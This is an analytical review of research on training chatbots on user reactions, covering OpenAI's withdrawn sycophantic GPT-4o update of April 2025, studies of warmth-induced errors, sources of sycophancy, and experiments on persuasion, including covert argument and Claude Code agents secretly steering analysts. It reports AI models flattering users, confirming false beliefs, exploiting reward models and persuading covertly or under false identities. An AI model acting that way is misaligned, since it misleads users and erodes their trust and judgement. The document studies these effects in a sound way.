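Singh and colleagues checked accuracy in two ways. The trained models did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, so training had not made them generally less truthful. That test did not assess whether their marketing was true. In a more relevant check, GPT-4o judged that 88.3% of rewritten tweets matched the facts in the originals. Factual checks miss exaggeration, though, such as when the model rewrote a tweet about a two-storey house plan as a claim about an "everlasting first impression". The researchers did not measure whether readers felt misled or made worse decisions.

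The researchers defend the word "persuasion" on the grounds that the skill carried over to other tasks. One task used Anthropic's data on people who had rated a claim before and after reading an argument. Training raised the rank correlation between the model's predictions and people's final opinions from 0.07 to 0.47. But the model's input included each person's initial opinion, so it could have done well by learning that most people hardly change their minds. Predicting an opinion is also different from changing one, and the researchers did not test whether the rewritten tweets changed anyone's opinion.

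### Disclosures from 2026

More recent work shows that developers still use live behaviour to train and judge their models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in a live product, trained with a reward that combines a preference model with several models that predict what users will do. The developers gave the prediction models a secondary role because the user data behind them was noisy even after extensive filtering, and they could control the quality of preference data more closely. Meta made a similar choice when it gave hearts less weight than helpfulness.

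*CharacterFlywheel* also uses the reward models to check new versions before release. On its own, this check would miss replies that exploit an error in the reward models, because the same error would raise the score in both training and the check. Jiang and colleagues' second reward model partly addressed this problem.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a live test in the AI search service of RedNote, a social-media platform, with 10% of the traffic going to each experimental group. The new model improved the main measures of engagement, which the paper interprets as a sign that people needed to rephrase their questions less often. In a search service, another message from the user may mean that the first answer failed, although Chai's app counted it as success.

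### Why more engagement need not mean changed beliefs

The live tests at Chai and Meta are good evidence about behaviour, because they involved many people who were using a product for their own reasons. But none of them measured what people believed.

A rise in clicks like the one AdLlama achieved can happen without the advertisement changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a shop advertises new washing machines, and a new text raises clicks from 31 to 33 per thousand views. The two extra clicks may come from people whose machines had already broken and who noticed the new text more easily. The advertisement would then have attracted more buyers without changing anyone's mind about whether to repair or replace a machine. The test also doesn't measure what effect the text had in the 967 views that produced no click.

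Beliefs can also change without any change in clicks. If an advertisement claims that old washing machines often flood kitchens, a reader may start to worry about hers but do nothing until it next makes a noise, and then buy a new one from a different shop. Neither clicks nor the advertiser's sales figures would show the harm.

Retention does not measure changes in belief either. A company's records look the same whether a user returns to a companion chatbot for its stories or because it has convinced her that nobody else understands her. Engagement can even rise when persuasion fails, for example if people keep writing to argue.

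To measure persuasion, a company would have to survey random samples of each version's users, including those who had stopped using it, about the relevant belief. If it surveyed only the users who stayed, a change in who stayed could look like a change in belief. To measure deception, it would also have to check the model's claims, and to measure welfare, it would need later outcomes such as returned purchases, regret or loneliness. Chai and Meta could have added some of these measures to their tests, since they had already divided their users into groups.

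## A deployment that went wrong: ChatGPT's update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI ran a similar live test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in the test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Four days after the release began, the company started withdrawing it because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's two public accounts show how favourable user feedback led the company to make a mistake, but not how much of the mistake came from training on that feedback.

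### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

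OpenAI already trained its models on several reward signals. The company believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's shorter post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI is more cautious in the later account, where its early assessment is that each change may have played a part, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

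A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, and three training changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering reply's score. Any one change leaves the correction 0.6 points ahead, but all three put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and the optimisation pressure, β, is 10, the theoretical formula predicts flattery in about 0.25% of replies after one change, 12% after two and 88% after all three. A developer who tested each change separately would see almost no flattery.

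### Good test results and a few doubts

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests using fixed sets of questions that covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress.

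OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the update. But their ratings were the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so they were a poor check on the update.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its change in tone and style. The company had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

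The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI called the April version HH internally. Four employees said that users in the live test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much, and set up an internal chat channel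 to discuss the problem.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also state the cause more firmly than OpenAI does. They report that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Employees may have concluded this privately, but the article gives no measurements to separate this cause from the others.

Many users complained about HH as soon as it came out, although users in the live test had liked it. Both reactions could be genuine, because people who complain online are not a random sample, and someone who enjoys praise in one conversation may tire of it after a week. A minority who strongly disliked the replies could also go unnoticed in a live test if only averages are reported.

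### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the live results looked good. It planned an extra trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose between several personalities. OpenAI did not commit in either account to stop training on ratings.

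Withdrawing the update solved only part of the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered GG too sycophantic. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, but some users found it cold. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

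That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the company's statement that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites another reason from the Wall Street Journal: officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

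### Reported harm and unproven causes

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporting does not show how many of them would have become ill anyway, or which replies caused the crises.

The best-known case is Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025. He had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT since March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI, which acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, without conceding that ChatGPT caused his death.

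A California judge has since combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, The Decoder reports. The plaintiffs allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) says the Raine case will bring the issue before a jury. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that the company broke the law.

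After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be 560,000 people among 800 million. This figure includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it estimates how many vulnerable people the product reaches rather than how many it harmed.

Most of the reported harm cannot be due to the April update alone, because that version, HH, was the default for only a few days. Raine's conversations about suicide began weeks earlier, and in March Altman was already receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The wider accusation concerns several versions of GPT-4o over many months.

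### What the case leaves open

Since OpenAI released several changes at once, outsiders cannot calculate how much of HH's sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. To find out, the company would have to train versions that each left out one change and give them all the same test for sycophancy. Neither of its accounts reports such a comparison or gives the weights of the reward signals.

Even that comparison might not clearly show how much each change contributed. In the made-up example, removing any one of the three changes would cut flattery from 88% to 12%, so each could seem responsible for most of the problem.

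GG's sycophancy is another reason for doubt. OpenAI says it added the ratings reward in the April update, which suggests that GG became sycophantic without it. But GG may have learned from user reactions in other ways. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two replies. The case therefore fits the theory that training for approval amplifies sycophancy, but it is not a clean test of that theory. Researchers have since tested some of the possible causes separately.

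### Training a model to sound warmer

OpenAI wanted the April update to improve ChatGPT's personality, and its testers noticed the change in tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a change in tone can make a model less accurate even without user ratings.

They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. The rewrites were supposed to keep the same content. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o and four open models, with roughly 8 to 70 billion weights, on these replies. They tested the original and warm versions of each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

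Warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine, and the estimated increase across all the tests was 7.43 points. The original models had low error rates on some tests, so the average relative increase was much larger, at 60.3%.

The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. That range may describe particular models or the harder questions that included emotions and false beliefs. A press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the range as "10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which turns percentage points into a relative increase and makes the effect look smaller.

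Warm models were also about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to endorse a false belief that the user had stated. The researchers also report this as 11 percentage points more errors. If the two figures describe the same comparison, the original models endorsed the false belief about 28% of the time and the warm models about 39%.

The next table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed with what the user wrote.

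| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models had an error rate about seven points higher even when the user had stated no opinion (first row), so only about four of the 11 points seem to come from extra agreement. In one example from the press release, the user simply asks whether the moon landings were real, and the warm model replies that people hold differing opinions.

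To check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The press release describes cold models as equally accurate, which is roughly right for those three. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points.

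The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, except that the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem, much as OpenAI did.

One weakness of the study is that its warm training replies contained validating language by design. A model that learns to validate feelings may easily validate beliefs too, so the results do not show that friendliness without validation would do the same harm. Ibrahim similarly says in PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* that she does not think the lesson is that warmth is bad.

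The study shows that a company could make GPT-4o more sycophantic by changing only its tone. It does not show that users rate warmer responses more highly, although Meta's chatbot became more cheerful when Meta trained it to earn "Love" reactions.

### Tracing agreement to its sources

*From Preference Data to Personalization* compares three possible sources of sycophancy: people's choices between replies, the instructions given to automated judges, and information about the user. A language model graded each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgements matched those of human experts in about 92% of cases.

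For the first source, the Meta researchers graded how validating the replies were in three public collections of human preferences. In the collection from Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more validating than the other in 28.4% of comparisons, less validating in 19.8%, and tied in the rest. The gap of 8.6 percentage points was similar in a collection from paid crowdworkers, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

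The difference was sharpest when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as blaming someone unfairly. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. The overall preference for agreement was weak, but it was strong in the kind of personal conversation where ChatGPT's flattery worried people. The researchers did not train a model on these preferences, so they did not measure how much sycophancy doing so would produce.

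For the second source, they trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and had another language model score its replies. The scoring instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. Claude Opus wrote them without being told anything about sycophancy, but some of them rewarded it anyway. The instructions for social harmony, for example, were to favour replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

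After 1,000 training steps, models trained to follow 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies. The figure was 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite values and 37.9% when they were neutral. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The gap was still growing when training ended, so longer training might have widened it. The experiment shows that a company can make a model somewhat more sycophantic without collecting any user ratings.

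The third source had the largest measured effect. The researchers gave 14 finished models a message from an invented user, sometimes preceded by a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the user and the profile. The profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

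This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory made GPT-4o more sycophantic for some users. It does not prove that memory matters more than training, because the experiments used different models, and the one in the training experiment was deliberately small. The profiles were also synthetic and designed to match the message, whereas a real assistant's memory may contain little that is relevant to the question.

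### What sycophantic answers do to people

Studies of models alone show how often the models agree with users, but not whether the agreement affects anyone. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students debugged two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the sycophantic one confirmed them and the other corrected them.

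With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs. Yet they rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. If the same is true of ChatGPT's users, their thumbs-up ratings will often not show whether it corrected a mistake or confirmed one. The sample is small, though, and the researchers built the sycophantic chatbot to agree with errors, so the study shows what strong sycophancy can do rather than how an ordinary assistant affects students.

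Blatant flattery is easier to notice. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions in which users described detecting it by deliberately proposing bad ideas or comparing ChatGPT's answers with another chatbot's. These users had chosen to write about the problem, so they may not be typical. Some users valued the affirmation, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. Such accounts are as hard to verify as claims of harm, but a full assessment has to include both.

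In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured how participants felt about the chatbot and about the people close to them, because personal advice has no correct answers to score against. In the longest of their five experiments, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot.

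People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than those who used the neutral one. They also reported lower satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. The researchers suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and families.

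In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. If OpenAI lets users choose a personality, as it plans to, many may therefore choose the sycophantic behaviour it withdrew.

The evidence that sycophantic chatbots harm users' judgement is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation with such a chatbot left people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in their own test with 1,099 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of a neutral chatbot did.

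### When confirming a belief counts as influence

Hackenburg and colleagues tested models that argued for political positions the researchers had assigned. A sycophantic model instead supports whatever the user already thinks, so it may seem to have no persuasive effect.

Suppose a customer is 70% sure that her washing machine is beyond repair, and an honest assistant would bring her down to 30% by explaining that the filter is blocked. A flattering assistant agrees with her, and she stays at 70%. The flattering assistant has had no effect on her belief compared with no conversation, but it has left her 40 points further from the truth than the honest assistant would have.

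Confirmation therefore counts as influence when it changes what someone believes, how confident she is or what she does. If she would have been just as sure and bought a new machine anyway, the assistant did not influence her. *Invisible Saboteurs* reports a clear case of influence through confirmation, because the same students corrected more of their misconceptions with the other chatbot.

A chatbot can strengthen people's intentions to act without making them more confident in their views. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, but they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. The experiment did not measure whether they acted on it. When confirming people's views does make them more confident, their confidence can build up over a long conversation, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

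The usual measure of a persuasive effect, the average change in opinion, can miss this influence. In a study, half the participants might rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and half at 60. If a sycophantic model moves the first group to 30 and the second to 70, the average stays at 50, so the measured effect is zero even though everyone has moved ten points. To detect the influence, researchers have to compare people who started with the same opinion, and to learn whether it did harm, they also need to know who was right.

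## Field evidence: does persuasive skill change minds outside the laboratory?

Two studies from 2026 found different but compatible results on how easily language models change people's minds. In one, models out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in paid text conversations. In the other, a chatbot that people used for eight weeks covertly argued against their view of an economic policy, and their views hardly changed. The results are compatible because the first study measured how persuasive a model can be with someone's full attention, while the second relied on the subject coming up naturally in conversation.

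### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Software assigned them at random to a human persuader, a language model, or a control conversation with a model about a non-political topic. Persuasive conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

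To find strong human opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies for the contest, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

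The table gives each group's persuasive effect and the models' lead over it, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

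The coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that showed the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The 4.1-point lead comes from a slightly different calculation, which puts the lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points.

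Hackenburg and colleagues used six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to persuade by providing information. They don't describe any post-training for persuasion. Commercial models with a suitable prompt therefore beat the experts, but the contests don't show what further training on people's reactions would add. In their 2025 political experiments, they did test models that they had post-trained for persuasion.

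### Why the models won

The models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers added a condition that held models to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit each day with this formula:

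today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51.

Under these limits, the models lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and tied with the coached debaters. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much.

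This suggests that the models won mainly by giving more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limits changed length, speed and information together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Participants were very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A developer who rewards persuasion therefore can't rely on the audience to penalise false claims.

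### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a control model, a professional canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective (nearly three times in an earlier version of the paper) is based on the ratio of these increases, not of the total amounts given. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain.

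Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that success in persuading people to give fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. The objection is fair, because giving away 40 pence of an unexpected bonus is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to a monthly payment from one's own bank account.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

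### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups to test persuasion during ordinary use. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

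Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The sample is large enough to make a big average effect of the covert chatbot unlikely. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or as high as about 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range.

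The average effect reflects both how often the topic arose and how well the arguments worked. If the policy came up in conversations with one user in ten, and the arguments moved each of those users by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average could be the same if the policy came up with everyone and the arguments barely worked. The first case would mean that covert argument is powerful but opportunities for it are rare, and the second would mean that it is weak.

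Timing may also explain some of the difference. The open conversation came at the end, whereas covert arguments could have come weeks before the final survey, leaving time for their effects to fade.

Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the weak result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. In one condition, participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions before discussing a political issue with it. The reported effect gives no reason to expect an open conversation to work ten times better than a covert one of the same length and focus.

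Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. One such study that he co-wrote, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), surveyed 19,145 people and found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The field result is compatible with this finding, since it shows that an advantage in a prearranged conversation can nearly disappear when the conversation has to arise by chance.

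Kalla's experiment covers only one economic policy and a chatbot that waited for the subject to come up. A chatbot that steered people towards politics might have had a larger effect, but users might have found it irritating and left. The experiment also does not test flattery, since the covert chatbot argued against each user's view instead of confirming it.

### The argument that attention is the limit

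Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, with the cost of reaching people included in both figures. The saving is only 25–52%, even though a model can produce arguments for very little money, so most of the remaining cost presumably goes to getting voters to listen.

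The contests against experts also support this argument, though less obviously. The models wrote 294 words per message, so a participant in a six-turn conversation had to read nearly 1,800 words. The models' lead over the best human persuaders depended on this volume of text, which a model has little chance to use on a person who won't read that much about tax policy.

Simon also says that established views are even harder to shift, but the short-term evidence supports this claim less well. Among contest participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Kalla's open conversation also challenged people's existing views and had a large effect. The ten-month follow-up suggests that making a new opinion last is harder than producing it.

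Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if these models' persuasive skill carried over to the real world, we should see its effects, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the models. He finds no evidence of such effects. Kalla's result, published eight days later, fits his view.

A lack of visible results is weak evidence that covert persuasion fails, because the people who use it try to hide it. A shift of one or two points in an election would also be hard to trace to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but those reports don't show whether the conversations persuade anyone.

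Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the contests. His best guess is that current models are between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. He includes capturing attention and building relationships in persuasion, so he counts a model that can't get people to listen as less skilled. Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle. The difference matters for training because developers can reward a model for getting attention as well as for arguing.

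Linch also describes an exception to the lack of field evidence. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts seem to have ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and it is unclear from the ranking whether this helped. The result suggests that models can persuade people outside a paid study, though people on this forum had already invited counterarguments.

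### Small effects across many users

Even a very small average effect could matter across a large population. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, split evenly for and against a policy, and it covertly argues with the opponents. If one in a hundred opponents changes sides, 50,000 people switch and support among users rises from 50% to 50.5%, which could decide a very close referendum.

The arithmetic is sound, but Kalla's experiment only weakly supports the assumption behind it. The effect he measured may be close to zero, and multiplying it by ten million does not make it more certain. For the estimate to hold, opinions would also have to stay changed until the vote, and no rival chatbot could be pushing equally hard the other way. A company willing to alter its assistant for everyone would at least already have an audience, and finding one is the main obstacle for an outside campaign.

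### Sales and companionship

Politics may be an unusually hard test, because most people don't open a chatbot to discuss economic policy, whereas shoppers are already considering a purchase. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper on a sales agent trained on commercial conversations, cites a field study by Fang and colleagues in which a chatbot on a large retail platform increased sales by 16.3% compared with no service. More shoppers completed a purchase, and neither product returns nor ratings got worse.

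This is direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people do in a real market. It is weaker evidence of persuasive skill, because the chatbot was compared with no help. A customer may buy a washing machine simply because the chatbot confirms that it will fit under her worktop. The stable return rate is also evidence against widespread deception, at least of the kind buyers discover after delivery.

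*Selling in the Wild* also cites a loan-renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself early in the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The experiment dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence about current language models, and customers may now react differently to learning that they are talking to a chatbot.

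The evidence on companion chatbots is less direct. A companion chatbot can hold many conversations about a user's family, health or money, so its opportunities to persuade are not limited to politics. In the three-week experiment on personal advice, a sycophantic chatbot strengthened people's intentions to follow its advice, but the researchers did not measure whether people actually followed it. Neither Kalla's experiment nor the contests tested whether months with a companion chatbot change a person's beliefs or decisions.

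### Products that already hold attention

A company whose chatbot people use every day has less need to buy attention, and optimisation can increase the attention the chatbot gets, as Chai's retention gains showed. If persuasion is limited by a lack of attention, training for engagement might remove that limit. Kalla's experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea, because participants had a chatbot for eight weeks and their view of one policy did not change much.

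Access may matter more when a model is persuading users about their own task. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming programme. They made four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers set each agent to favour one option, chosen by coin toss. The agent had to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence favoured the other option.

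On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Those who already had a preference abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with it and 6% when the agent agreed. Although 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% openly acknowledged doing so. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agents had less influence on the main decision. When the agents favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agents opposed it. By then the analysts had numerical results and a stated threshold to guide them, although the agents' earlier advice could have affected those results.

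This experiment shows that covert influence can be strong when people are already paying attention and have no firm view. But the conditions were artificial. The programme was fictional, both options were reasonable, and the researchers had strengthened the agents' preferences. An analyst might resist more if a wrong choice could lose her a client. The agents also followed instructions to favour an option, so the result does not show that training for engagement would produce such preferences.

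Neither Kalla's experiment nor the expert contests tested a deployed model that its developer had spent months optimising on its users' reactions. Such a model could learn when to raise a subject and which users respond to pressure. Because users often reward agreement, it might also learn to avoid arguments and make people more confident in what they already believe.

A company could test this by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that it retrains every week on their reactions and others to one that stays the same. It would ask both groups about the same beliefs at the start and several months later. It could add a third group, whose chatbot learns from the same reactions but with a separate reward for accuracy, to see whether it can keep the gains in engagement without misleading users.
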